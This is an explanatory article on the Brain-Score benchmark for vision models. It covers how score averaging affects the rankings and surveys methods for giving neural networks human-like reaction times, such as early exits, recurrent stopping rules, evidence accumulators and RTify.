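Model C ranks first on the plain average because it leads A by 0.10 in behaviour and trails it by only 0.04 in neural score. A ranks first on both alternatives because it is best on neural data and in the middle on behaviour, while C is best on behaviour but worst on neural data.

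On the real scores, the ranking from z-scores had a correlation of 0.92 with Brain-Score's own ranking, while the ranking from average ranks had a correlation of only 0.47. Ahlert and colleagues say the changes are arguably not "dramatic", which seems fair for 0.92 but an understatement for 0.47. Z-scores changed the ranking less partly because a few models had extreme neural scores. These outliers inflate the standard deviation, so the neural differences among the other models stay small after conversion, and behavioural scores still largely determine their order.

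Neither alternative is clearly better than the plain average. A z-score depends on which other models are on the platform, so a model's score could change when someone uploads another. Ranks discard the size of the gaps, so a lead of 0.001 counts the same as a lead of 0.1. Both also magnify small differences, which mostly adds noise to the ranking if neural scores are close together because the recordings are not sensitive enough to distinguish the models. The plain average keeps a fixed scale, but it fits poorly with the founders' wish for models that do well on everything, since a strong behavioural score can make up for a mediocre neural one.

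One likely reason behavioural scores are more spread out is that strong models have similar neural scores. EPFL's *New preprint* (2025), an announcement from the Swiss university where Schrimpf now works, reports that larger networks with more training data keep getting closer to human behaviour, while their neural scores level off. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Schrimpf, 2026) reports the same levelling off with more pretraining, for over 600 models and every type of brain recording tested.

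The other reason is that, as Ahlert and colleagues found, the behavioural measures correlated strongly with each other, especially the many that use the 2021 images. Averaging ten measures that rise and fall together leaves nearly all of their spread, whereas averaging ten unrelated ones cuts it to about a third, because a model's good and bad results cancel out. The neural measures agreed more within brain areas than between them, so more of their spread probably disappeared in the average.

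Among 80 models with a full set of scores, the average correlation between measures across the whole platform was only 0.198, and some neural measures correlated negatively with behavioural ones. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the measures are sound, likeness to human perception has several dimensions. In that case, no average will summarise it well, and someone who wants a model of V4 or of human errors should look at those scores directly. The researchers also suggest that a ranking might give less weight to a high IT score when the same model does badly on V1 and V2, since the model may match IT through processing unlike the brain's.

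### The leaderboard in 2026

Brain-Score has grown from three benchmarks in 2018 to more than 100, according to a June 2026 description of its code in *brain-score repositories* on Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. The benchmarks cover neural recordings from the four areas of the ventral stream and behavioural tests such as the ones above. BERG's *brainscore_vision* tool offers hundreds of vision models for simulating the responses of neurons.

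The weighting does not appear to have changed since 2024. In December 2025, Brain-Score's home page, *Integrative Benchmarks*, still described a ranking by average score across all benchmarks. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (April 2026) used the same summary scores: one for each brain area, one for neural data, one for behaviour and an overall average. The percentages from Ahlert and colleagues may still have changed, because they depend on which benchmarks and models are on the platform.

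When someone adds a benchmark, the platform can run existing models on it, as Brain-Score's *Submission System* explains. A model's rank can therefore change even if the model does not, so a claim that it is "first on Brain-Score" needs a date.

The types of model at the top have changed too. In 2018, the leaders were DenseNet-169 and ResNet-101, both deep feedforward networks, and the recurrent CORnet-S. In 2024, Ahlert and colleagues found a Convolutional Vision Transformer in first place. It combines filters over small patches of the image, as in older networks, with a mechanism called attention that relates distant patches to each other. A version of ResNeXt, a relative of ResNet, came second. It had been trained on a very large set of loosely labelled images. Both models were feedforward. The best behavioural scores at the time were about 0.6 and the best neural scores about 0.5, so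 no overall score could have been much above 0.55.

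## Why most high-ranking models have no reaction time

A standard feedforward network turns an image into a list of probabilities in a single pass that takes the same time for every image. A person looks until an answer seems good enough. This takes longer for some images than for others, and the person may give a different answer the next time they see the same image. To have reaction times like a person's, the network would need an amount of computation that depends on the image, some variation from trial to trial, and a stopping rule.

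### The missing ingredients

In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev describe ordinary networks as static, meaning that they spend the same time on every image, and deterministic. The researchers asked 60 people to identify handwritten digits under light or heavy visual noise, and all 60 took longer on average when the noise was heavy. An ordinary network would go through the same steps at both noise levels.

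"Deterministic" means that the same image always produces the same output. Each person in the experiment saw 480 images twice, and on average they gave a different answer the second time for 36% of the images. This happened more often with heavy noise and when people were trying to answer quickly. Some of the variation probably comes from drifting attention and has little to do with vision, but an ordinary network would change its answer for 0% of the images.

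A deterministic model gives the same output every time it sees an image. Brain-Score's behavioural benchmarks can work around this for choices by treating the model's probabilities as the shares of trials on which it picks each object, but no such conversion exists for times. Most of people's responses are fairly quick, with a long tail of slow ones, and wrong answers tend to be slower than right ones. Such a model could have at best one time per image. That might be enough to predict average times, but not to predict their spread or explain why the same person is slower on the trials where they get an image wrong.

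A stopping rule determines when processing ends and a response begins. *Distributional signatures of computation* (2026), which treats reaction time as a practical measure of how long a computation takes, includes two models with a stopping rule. Their task is to find a small emoticon, seven pixels by seven, in a field of black and white pixels. The models take noisy samples and update the probability that the emoticon is at each location. Once the probability at any location exceeds a threshold, they report the emoticon there. When the evidence is weak, the models need more samples to reach the threshold, so they respond later. A lower threshold gives faster answers but more mistakes, which is the speed-accuracy trade-off.

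These two models have a decision process, but they work from numbers that describe the display instead of the image itself, so they would break Brain-Score's rule that a model must start from what the eye sees. A feedforward network processes the image but largely lacks a decision process. Adding a threshold to its final output wouldn't help. If the threshold is 0.90 and the network gives its best answer a probability of 0.60, it does no further processing that could raise that probability.

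### Run time on a computer

The time a computer takes to run a network doesn't depend on how hard the image is. The first layer of CORnet-S, for example, moves filters of 7 × 7 pixels across a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, two pixels at a time. Applying each filter takes 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 multiplications at each of 112 × 112 positions, or about 1.8 million in total. The pixel values affect the results of the multiplications but not their number, so an image of a car on an empty road takes as long to process as one of a zebra behind a fence.

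A model's run time depends on the processor, the software and how many images the computer handles at once. A new graphics card might halve it without changing the model. Deeper networks usually take longer than shallow ones, but they take longer on every image, so the extra time doesn't show which images are hard. If the run times are the same for every image, their correlation with human reaction times is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of the run times, which is zero. In practice, small fluctuations in the computer's speed would produce some spread, and any correlation would be due to chance.

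### What Brain-Score asks a model for

Brain-Score's *BrainModel interface* documents the commands that benchmarks use to run experiments on a model. One command sets a task, another starts a recording, and a third shows the images. There are four tasks:

| Task | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Passive viewing | Nothing |
| Labelling | One label per image |
| Probabilities | A probability for each label, for each image |
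| Odd one out | Which of three images differs from the other two |

Only the recording command involves time. A benchmark specifies a brain area and one or more time windows, such as 70–170 ms, and the model returns its activations for each window. Brain-Score's *Source code for brainscore_vision.model_interface* lists the same four tasks, none of which returns a time.

According to Brain-Score's documentation, benchmarks "only interact with models through the methods defined in the interface". None of those methods returns a reaction time, so no current benchmark that follows the interface, public or private, can collect reaction times for scoring, even from a model that produces them.

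The interface also loses trial-to-trial variation. A benchmark can specify how many times a model should repeat the images, but the model is supposed to return the average over the repetitions. According to Brain-Score, models without randomness can probably ignore the number of repetitions. A fifth task that returned a time for each trial would probably be easy to program, but most of the models now on the platform would have no reaction time to return.

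### Object solution times

The closest thing to a reaction time in Brain-Score's history is the object solution time, which is when activity in IT becomes sufficient to identify the object in an image. This measure comes from the experiment with control and challenge images in *Evidence that recurrent circuits* (Kar et al., 2019), where it was about 30 ms later for the challenge images.

To find an image's solution time, Kar et al. counted the spikes at 424 sites in IT in consecutive 10 ms windows. For each window, they trained ten simple classifiers, one per object, to recognise the object from a weighted sum of the counts. They tested the classifiers on images left out of the training and calculated a d′ for each image, which measures how well the activity distinguishes its object from the other nine. The solution time is when this d′ first reaches the d′ of the monkeys' own choices on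 the same image, within the error of the monkeys' value.

Suppose the monkeys' d′ for a picture of a bear is 2.0, and the classifiers reach 1.8 in the window centred on 115 ms and 2.3 in the next, centred on 125 ms. A straight line between these two points reaches 2.0 at 115 + 10 × (0.2 / 0.5) = 119 ms, which is the solution time.

Each image therefore has its own threshold, which is lower for images that the monkeys often get wrong. This could have distorted the comparison between control and challenge images, so Kar et al. matched the two sets on the monkeys' accuracy. IT reached the threshold for about 97% of the control images and 91% of the challenge images.

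Several checks suggest that the 30 ms lag is real. When Kar et al. equalised properties such as brightness and contrast across the two sets, a lag of about 24 ms remained. They also found a lag of about 34 ms in older recordings from two monkeys that had never learned the task. Classifiers trained on early time windows also did badly on late ones, so the pattern of activity must change over time as well as get stronger.

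A solution time is still not a reaction time, most clearly because it can be calculated when there is no reaction. Kar et al. calculated solution times for monkeys that were only looking at the pictures, and these correlated at 0.76 with those from the task.

Even during the task, the monkeys could not respond as soon as IT activity contained the answer, because the two choices did not appear until 200 ms after the start of the image. By then, IT activity had usually contained the answer for more than 50 ms. The monkeys then had to find the right object on the screen and look at it. This may partly explain why challenge images delayed their responses by only 12 ms, compared with 30 ms in IT.

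The researchers also set the threshold afterwards, from the monkeys' average accuracy, and the monkey's brain doesn't apply it during a trial. The classifiers worked on activity averaged over many repetitions, so each image has a single solution time rather than a distribution of times. A solution time marks when the information was available to the rest of the brain, not when the animal decided to act on it.

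### How the benchmark treats a model without a time course

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) turned these measurements into a benchmark. It records a model's activations in each 10 ms window from 70 to 250 ms, trains a classifier for each window, and finds the time at which the model's d′ for an image reaches the monkeys' level. It drops any image that either the model or IT never solves. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's solution times and those from IT, so it depends only on the order in which the images are solved.

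A feedforward model has one set of activations for each image, so it returns the same ones for all 18 windows. If it solves an image, it does so in the first window. All its solution times are therefore tied, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. Kubilius and colleagues gave these models a score of 0, reasoning that they cannot capture neural dynamics. That convention is reasonable, but it gives models whose times cannot be compared with the monkeys' about the same score as models whose times are unrelated to the monkeys'.

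The convention affected the ranking. In 2019, the overall score was the average of four parts: V4, IT, behaviour and solution times. CORnet-S came first with 0.471, including 0.25 for solution times, so its other three parts must have averaged (4 × 0.471 − 0.25) / 3 = 0.54. A feedforward model with the same results on those three and zero for solution times would have scored only 0.41 overall. Kubilius and colleagues say that without the solution times CORnet-S was still "one of the top models", which is a weaker claim than first place.

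### CORnet-S has a time course but no decision

CORnet-S is recurrent because three of its four areas process their own output again. V1 runs once, V2 and IT each run twice, and V4 runs four times. No area sends signals back to an earlier one. IT therefore has two successive states, and Kubilius and colleagues assigned the first to the period up to 150 ms and the second to everything after that.

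With two states, the model can do little more than sort images into those it solves early and those it solves late. This limit doesn't explain why the correlation was only 0.25, because a model that perfectly separated the faster half of the images from the slower half would get about 0.87. The result was still far from chance (p < 10⁻⁶), and nobody had trained CORnet-S on the monkeys' solution times, so its second step seems to capture something about which images need longer.

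There is other evidence that the steps of a recurrent network can resemble the passage of time in IT. Kar et al. tested an earlier version of CORnet and found that its first passes predicted early IT activity better than its later passes, which were better at predicting late activity. A feedforward network has to use the same activations to predict both. AlexNet accounted for 44% of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% later. *Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex* describes a similar drop for models that process videos one frame at a time, from about 51% of the variance at 70–170 ms to about 19% at 470–570 ms.

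But CORnet-S has no stopping rule. For every image, it runs V2 twice, V4 four times and IT twice, and a classifier then reads the final state of IT. Kubilius and colleagues chose these numbers because they gave the smallest network with the best scores. The network carries out the second IT step even if the object is already clear after the first. In the solution-time benchmark, the classifiers for each time window come from the benchmark, and the threshold comes from the monkey data. As released, CORnet-S is static and deterministic, like AlexNet.

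This limits which experiments researchers can repeat on such models. In a visual search task, people look for a target among other items, such as a red vertical bar among bars of other colours and angles. The classic finding is that for some targets, reaction time rises with the number of items. Nicholson and Prinz (2022), in *Could simplified stimuli change how the brain performs visual search tasks?*, gave search tasks to AlexNet, VGG16 and two versions of CORnet, including CORnet-S. The networks had two outputs, "target present" and "target absent", and the researchers measured how accuracy changed with the number of items. Some human studies also measure accuracy, after showing the display briefly, so the comparison is legitimate, but it leaves out the larger body of evidence on how long people search.

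### Confidence as a stand-in

A network's confidence after a single pass can predict how slowly people respond to an image. If the network gives "zebra" a probability of 0.95 for one photograph and 0.60 for another, people will probably take longer over the second. Clutter, blur and odd viewpoints tend to make an image hard for both networks and people.

Kar et al. found a related effect in the brain. For each image, they subtracted AlexNet's d′ from the monkeys' d′. This gap correlated at 0.44 with the solution time in IT, and predicted it better than the object's size, its position, or whether something partly covered it. CORnet-S scored only 0.25 with its two time steps, and AlexNet would have scored 0 on the same benchmark. The comparison is not quite fair, since the gap uses the monkeys' accuracy as well as the network's. Still, a measure that contains no timing information can roughly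 order images by solution time, so a good correlation with human reaction times is weak evidence that a model works through an image as people do.

Confidence also has no units of time. To get milliseconds from it, a researcher has to fit a formula to human data, such as

predicted RT = 900 − 400 × confidence

The two zebra photographs then get times of 520 and 660 ms. But the numbers 900 and 400 come from the human data, and the network determines only the order of the images and their relative spacing.

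When Kar et al. cut processing short with a scrambled picture, the monkeys' d′ was 0.5 lower for challenge images than for control images after 34 ms of viewing and 0.81 lower after 67 ms. The gap closed at longer durations. A model that builds up its answer over time could in principle predict how this gap grows and then closes. A single-pass network produces the same confidence for an image however long the monkey saw it, and it produces no earlier answer that could be used under time pressure.

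Brain-Score already collects probabilities, so a new benchmark could compare models' confidence with human reaction times and score nearly every model on the platform. This would be a useful test of whether the same images are hard for models and people, but it would not measure whether models take longer to process those images.

### No time as released, or none at all?

Researchers can sometimes get reaction times from a model that was released without them. Rafiei and colleagues describe MSDNet, a network with a classifier at each hidden layer that can stop as soon as one classifier's confidence is high enough. The same approach would work for many feedforward networks, with the number of layers passed standing in for time. For CORnet-S, a researcher could read out an answer after each IT step and stop when its probability passes a threshold, although with two steps there would be only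 two possible times. Other networks are designed to take a varying amount of time. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) reports that the time one such network takes on each photograph correlates with how long people take.

Adding early exits to a network makes it a different model from the one on the leaderboard. Its early answers will sometimes differ from those the full network would give, so its accuracy, pattern of errors and behavioural score can change. If the researcher trains only the new classifiers and leaves the original weights unchanged, the activations stay the same up to the exit, but the later layers have no activity to compare with IT. Researchers therefore can't assume the old scores apply to the new model. Someone also has to choose the threshold for exiting, and if they choose it to match human reaction times, some of the model's agreement with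 people comes from that choice.

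## Ways to give a vision model a reaction time

A model's reaction time is usually a count, such as the number of layers, time steps or repeated passes it goes through before responding. What researchers count determines how many different times the model can produce and whether those times vary from trial to trial. As with confidence, converting these counts into milliseconds requires human data, but researchers can correlate them with human times without converting them.

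### Answering before the last layer

In the early-exit network MSDNet (Multi-Scale Dense Network), the reaction time is the number of layers an image passes through before a classifier's confidence reaches a set threshold. Suppose three successive classifiers would give "zebra" probabilities of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.98. The network stops at the second classifier if the threshold is 0.90 and at the third if it is 0.95. The threshold therefore sets the trade-off between speed and accuracy.

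Early exits save computation, but they give only a rough model of reaction time. A network with five classifiers can produce only five different times, and it always gives the same image the same time. Rafiei and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that people can base a decision directly on early visual cortex, as an early exit implies. The times would also be too close together. If each of eight layers stood for a brain area, at 10 ms per area, the first and last exits would be only 70 ms apart, while human reaction times range from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds.

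CNet (Parallel Cascaded Network) delays the signals between parts of the network. It is a residual network, made of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Normally, each block runs only after the one before it has finished. In CNet, all the blocks update at every time step, using whatever input has reached them so far, and a signal takes one step to get from one block to the next. With three blocks, the first settles after one step and the third after three. The final readout can give an answer at any step, but an early answer is based on incomplete input to the later blocks.

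CNet's reaction time is the number of these steps it takes before stopping. *Improving Anytime Prediction with Parallel Cascaded Networks and a Temporal-Difference Loss* (2021), which introduced CNet, tests three ways to decide when to stop, using a confidence threshold, a fixed deadline or a learned rule. For the learned rule, a small recurrent network takes the sequence of outputs as input and predicts whether further computation would change the answer. This uses more information than a threshold, which can't distinguish an answer that has been stable for ten steps from one that has just appeared with the same confidence.

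CNet responds sooner when an object looks typical and the background is clear than when the object is unusual or the scene is cluttered. Its main limits are that it is deterministic and that it needs at least one block for each distinct reaction time.

### Running a recurrent network until it is certain

A recurrent network can keep processing an image without more layers. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues built one called BLNet in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (2020). Each of BLNet's seven convolutional layers receives input from the layer below and from its own previous state. One time step is a complete sweep through the layers, and the network can make up to eight sweeps. After each sweep, it outputs category probabilities and averages them with those from earlier sweeps.

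The network stops when it is certain enough, which the researchers measure by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

pₖ is the probability of category k. The entropy H is 0 if one category has all the probability, and 1 bit if two categories have half each. The reaction time is the first step at which H falls below a threshold, or the last step if it never does.

Suppose a network must decide whether a picture shows something animate, and it stops once the entropy of its answer falls below 0.5 bits. For an easy picture, the probability of "animate" might be 0.80 after the first step and 0.92 after the second. The entropies are 0.72 and 0.40, so the network stops at step 2. For a hard picture, the probabilities might be 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.83 and 0.90. Entropy then falls from 0.99 to 0.47, and the network stops at step 5.

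With more than two categories, entropy depends on both the highest probability and how the rest is divided among the other categories. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.37 bits. A rule based only on the highest probability would treat the two cases the same.

Spoerer and colleagues tested the model against 20 people, who saw each of 96 photographs six times and pressed one of two keys to say whether it showed something animate. The task was so easy that median accuracy was 100% for 91 of the photographs. People's choices were therefore almost useless for telling models apart, but they were still consistently slower on some photographs than on others.

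The researchers trained an animacy readout for each of the network's eight steps, using a separate set of 899 images. They then chose the entropy threshold that gave the highest correlation between the network's times and human reaction times. To avoid testing on the data used for fitting, they repeatedly left out one photograph and one person, set the threshold on the other 95 photographs and 19 people, and predicted the missing time.

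They also gave feedforward networks reaction times, using eight readouts spaced through each network's layers. A network's reaction time was the position of the first readout to pass its own fitted threshold. The most demanding comparison was with B-U, which had the same sequence of computations as BLNet but separate weights for every step, giving it 212.7 million weights instead of BLNet's 28.9 million.

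BLNet predicted human reaction times better than every feedforward network, including B-U, when it was trained on ecoset, an image set chosen to reflect the categories that matter to people. When trained on ImageNet, it did no better than two of the feedforward networks. All the models were less consistent with individual people than people were with each other.

Spoerer and colleagues conclude that reusing the same connections may be important for explaining human reaction times. But in one of their controls, no feedforward network significantly outperformed a version of BLNet with random, untrained weights. The recurrent networks' readout also carried its previous output forward to the next step, while each readout on a feedforward network worked independently. Some of BLNet's advantage may therefore come from carrying output forward rather than from what its recurrent connections learned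 about objects.

BLNet is also deterministic, and its eight steps allow only eight different reaction times. Adding steps takes more memory because the usual way of training a recurrent network stores every intermediate state.

### Adding up uncertainty over time

In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) ran a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps, usually 40, instead of using a threshold, and measured its total uncertainty over those steps. They could run this many steps because their training method pushes the network towards a stable state and needs much less memory.

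The network's outputs are amounts of evidence for each category. In the standard form of this approach, called evidential deep learning, each of K categories has a value αₖ that starts at 1 and grows with the evidence. Uncertainty is

ε = K / Σₖ αₖ

With two categories and no evidence, ε is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. Eight units of evidence for one category bring it down to 2 / (9 + 1) = 0.2. The stand-in for reaction time is the area under the curve of uncertainty over time:

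ξ = ∫₀ᵀ ε(t) dt

If uncertainty over five steps is 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the uncertainty curve is about 1.9. If it falls more slowly, through 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the area is about 3.2. The scale is continuous, so two images can have slightly different values even when both become clear at the same step. But the network goes through every step for both images, and nothing in the model triggers a response.

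Goetschalckx and colleagues trained a separate network for each of four tasks, using only the correct answers and no human times:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Relation to the uncertainty measure |
|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | r = 0.31 with human times, when the answer was yes |
| Which basket will a ball fall into after bouncing off planks? | 84% | r = 0.31 with human times |
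| Does a path connect two points in a maze? | 99% | r = 0.84 with path length, when the answer was yes |
| Is a scene natural or made by people? | 73% on the images people saw | r = 0.19 with human times |

The high correlation for mazes is with path length. Longer paths are known to slow people down, but this correlation is weaker evidence than a comparison with people's times on the same mazes. The three correlations with human times are modest, accounting for 4% to 10% of the variance before any correction for noise.

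The dot task gives the most detailed evidence. Activity in the network started at the two dots and gradually filled the object, although nobody had trained it to trace objects. The network's uncertainty measure was higher when the dots were farther apart, when the path between them curved, and when they lay in a narrow part of the object. Earlier experiments had found similar effects of distance and narrow regions in people. In the maze task, however, junctions along the path slow people down but had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network may explore many paths at once.

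A more general objection to using uncertainty as reaction time comes from experiments cited in *RTify* (Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), in which the two moved in opposite directions or only one changed. A person under time pressure can answer quickly while feeling unsure, and a measure of uncertainty can't represent that decision to stop early.

### Repeated passes with random weights

RTNet, which Rafiei and colleagues introduced in 2024, produces variable reaction times by running a feedforward network repeatedly. The network is Bayesian, so training gives each connection a range of plausible weights instead of a single one. On each pass, RTNet draws a new weight for every connection and processes the image with the resulting network. It then adds the output for each choice to that choice's running total, or accumulator. The first total to reach a threshold determines the response,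 as in what psychologists call a race model, and the number of passes is the reaction time.

Suppose the threshold is 3. If an easy image adds 0.8 to the leading choice on every pass, the totals are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2, so the model responds at pass 4. A hard image that adds 0.45 per pass reaches 2.70 after six passes and 3.15 after seven, so the model responds at pass 7.

Random weights make these amounts vary. Suppose the hard image adds 0.45 on average to the right answer and 0.35 to a rival. Here are the running totals for two trials with the same image:

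| | Pass 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A, right answer | 0.45 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.50 | 3.05 | |
| Trial A, rival | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 2.00 | |
| Trial B, right answer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.25 | 2.70 |
| Trial B, rival | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 1.85 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 3.10 |

The model answers correctly at pass 6 in trial A and wrongly at pass 7 in trial B. If the noise on each pass is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently for each choice, the rival will be ahead after seven passes on about 27% of trials with the hard image. If the rival gains only 0.1 per pass on the easy image, it will be ahead after four passes on fewer than 0.1% of trials. Times also vary more for the hard image. The pass at which the right answer's total reaches 3 has a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 passes for the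 hard image and 0.7 for the easy one.

Changing the threshold produces a speed-accuracy trade-off. At a threshold of 1.5, the hard image would typically need 4 passes, and the rival would be ahead at that point on about 32% of trials. At a threshold of 6, the image would need 14 passes, and the rival would be ahead on 19% of trials. More passes help because the noise partly averages out while the difference between the two choices keeps accumulating.

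The totals can also provide a measure of confidence. Shekhar, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, compared seven ways of calculating it in RTNet. The difference between the two highest totals best matched people's own confidence ratings. In the examples without noise, this difference is 2.8 for the easy image and 0.7 for the hard one.

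RTNet can take any number of passes, so its depth doesn't limit the number of possible reaction times. However, seven passes take about seven times as much computation as one. Each pass starts afresh, whereas a brain's state depends on its state a moment before. The model also stops as soon as one total reaches the threshold, even if another is nearly as high, so some of its answers are close to guesses. Rafiei and colleagues note that people's decisions are often less than optimal too, so this may not be a fault in a model of people.

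In a more recent model, from *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues, 2025), a trained encoder turns each image into firing rates for 128 artificial neurons. The neurons fire at random at those rates, and a second network keeps updating the probability of each answer from the number of spikes so far. The model responds when the entropy of these probabilities falls below a threshold.

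On handwritten digits, the model's reaction times had the long tail of slow responses seen in people, and they rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, a pattern known as Hick's law. When a digit looked like both a 4 and a 7, the model responded slowly, sometimes answering 4 and sometimes 7. These results match general trends in human responses on one simple set of images, but the model has not yet predicted which particular digits people are slow to identify.

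### Training a model when to stop

The methods so far leave someone to choose a threshold or a measure of uncertainty. RTify, the method of Cheng and colleagues, learns the stopping rule. It starts with a trained recurrent network and leaves its weights alone. A small added function, f, turns the network's state hₜ at each step into an amount of evidence, which it adds to a running total:

Φₜ = f(h₁) + f(h₂) + … + f(hₜ)

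The model responds at the first step where Φₜ exceeds a threshold θ. Training adjusts both f and θ. The difficulty is that a reaction time is a whole number of steps. A tiny change to the threshold usually leaves it the same, which gives the training procedure no clue about which way to go. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat time as continuous and estimate how much a change in the threshold would delay the response:

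∂τ/∂θ ≈ 1 / (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Here τ is the reaction time. If the total is rising by 0.5 per step when it reaches the threshold, raising the threshold by 0.1 delays the response by about 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 steps.

With this estimate, the researchers can train the model directly on human reaction times. They can also train it without them, by penalising slow responses:

loss = classification error + λ × (output for the correct category) × τ

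The number λ sets how heavily the model is penalised for taking time. Because the penalty grows with the output for the correct category, the pressure to stop is strongest when the model already favours the right answer. Penalising time goes back at least to *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016), which proposed it so that networks would learn to trade accuracy against speed, much as people do under time pressure.

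Cheng and colleagues first tested RTify on moving dots. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 21 people judged, over about 40,000 trials, which way a cloud of dots was moving. Between 0.8% and 51.2% of the dots moved in the same direction, and the rest moved at random. They fitted the model to the full distribution of human reaction times for right and wrong answers, and it matched this better than an entropy threshold did at every level of difficulty. The version that didn't use human times also did better than the uncertainty measure of Goetschalckx and colleagues, though its times clustered too tightly around the most common values.

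The second test used human reaction times for the 1,320 object images from Kar et al. Cheng and colleagues took CORnet-S, increased the number of steps in its IT area from 2 to 20, trained it to recognise the ten kinds of object, and then added the stopping rule. The correlation between the model's times and the human times was 0.51 when they trained the rule on the human times, and 0.40 when they only penalised slowness.

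The uncertainty measure's correlation with human reaction times was 0.36 on the same images, compared with 0.40 for RTify. When the researchers removed the images with the highest uncertainty, the measure's correlation fell to 0.05, while RTify's was 0.41. The uncertainty measure could apparently identify a group of images that people responded to very slowly, but could not rank the rest by reaction time.

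Overfitting may have raised the correlation of 0.51, since the main text gives the network's accuracy on held-out images, 75.2%, but no separate held-out figure for reaction times. The network also chose among ten objects, while people chose between two, because the original experiment had not saved which pairs people saw. The data contained only one average time per image, so this test does not measure trial-to-trial variation. As described, RTify adds no noise of its own. Its times could vary with moving dots because the dots differed from trial to trial, but a still photograph does not change between trials.

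*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* independently supports the idea that penalizing a model for taking time is enough to produce somewhat human-like reaction times. Its recurrent network runs for five steps and learns how much weight to give the answer from each. The network's reaction time is measured as the average step number, using those weights. Across a set of small photographs, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.30 with people's median reaction times, and 0.26 after the researchers controlled for image difficulty. However, the network always runs all five steps, so the measure reflects how much it relies on later steps, not when it stops.

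### How much human data the models use

A correlation of 0.5 with human times means less if a model learned from those times than if it had never seen them. The methods above range from one extreme to the other:

| Model | Time analogue | Stopping rule | Variation for the same image | Human data used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | Layers passed | Confident enough at an exit | None | None required |
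| CNet | Steps between blocks | Confidence, deadline or learned rule | None | None required |
| BLNet | Sweeps through the network | Entropy below a threshold | None | Reaction times, to set the threshold |
| Goetschalckx and colleagues | Area under the uncertainty curve | None | None | None |
| RTNet | Passes with new weights | First total to reach a threshold | Random weights | Accuracy, to set image noise and thresholds |
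| Johnson and colleagues | Time spent collecting spikes | Entropy below a threshold | Random spikes | None |
| RTify, fitted | Recurrent steps | Total evidence above a learned threshold | None | Reaction times, to train the rule |
| RTify, penalised for time | Recurrent steps | Total evidence above a learned threshold | None | None |

Spoerer and colleagues used human reaction times to set only one number for BLNet, which leaves little room for overfitting, and they tested the model on photographs and people they had left out of the fitting. Rafiei and colleagues adjusted RTNet's thresholds and the noise in its images until its accuracy matched people's, but they didn't fit it to human reaction times, so its times for individual images are predictions.

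*Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) used human reaction times to train an MSDNet with five classifiers, each serving as a possible exit. The researchers divided the reaction times into fifths and assigned each training image a target exit accordingly. They wanted to improve recognition when images come from unfamiliar categories, and human reaction times may well help with that. But if this network exits early on images that people recognise quickly, it does so because it was trained to.

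Training a model on human reaction times is useful for predicting them accurately. A model that has never seen those times provides stronger evidence about why people are slower on some images, because any agreement must come from its task, its structure or its penalty for taking longer. On the object images, RTify explained 16% of the variance (0.40²) without training on human times and 26% (0.51²) with it. So at least three fifths of the variance the fitted version explained could be explained without any human times.

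### Adding a time to a high-ranking feedforward model

The most widely applicable method is to attach an accumulator to a network's final outputs. Cheng and colleagues did this with VGG-19, a 19-layer feedforward network. Their accumulator is based on the Wong-Wang model, in which groups of neurons representing different choices compete until the activity of one reaches a threshold. The original model handles two choices and takes a single number as input, such as the proportion of dots moving together. The new version has a group for each category and takes the network's outputs as input. After it was trained on human reaction times, its own times had a correlation of 0.49 with them on the object images.

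The VGG-19 result is almost the same as the 0.51 for the recurrent CORnet-S, which suggests that recurrence in the visual part of the model added little here. For a still image, VGG-19 sends the accumulator a fixed set of outputs, so any difference in reaction time between two images must come from those outputs. The accumulator converts the network's confidence into a time more flexibly than a linear formula would, but it receives no information about how the network reached its answer.

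Cheng and colleagues adapted VGG-19 to the ten object categories before adding the accumulator, but a model that already had suitable categories wouldn't need that step. The original network would still complete its usual pass, so its activations and neural scores would stay the same. A race between noisy totals could be added the same way. Rafiei and colleagues accept that this would make a deterministic network's answers vary, but object that it would put all the noise in the decision, whereas most of the variation in people probably comes from noisy sensory signals or from how the brain interprets them.

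Another option is to read answers from the intermediate layers. Spoerer and colleagues did this with several networks trained on ImageNet, including VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, training only the new readouts. This can reveal the order in which images become recognisable, unlike the final outputs alone.

Vision transformers, which include many of today's strongest vision models, make this easier. A transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Every layer updates all the tokens, along with an extra one that the network uses to classify the image. Goetschalckx and colleagues left transformers out of their study because these models have no dynamics from which to derive a time. More recent studies treat the layers as steps in time.

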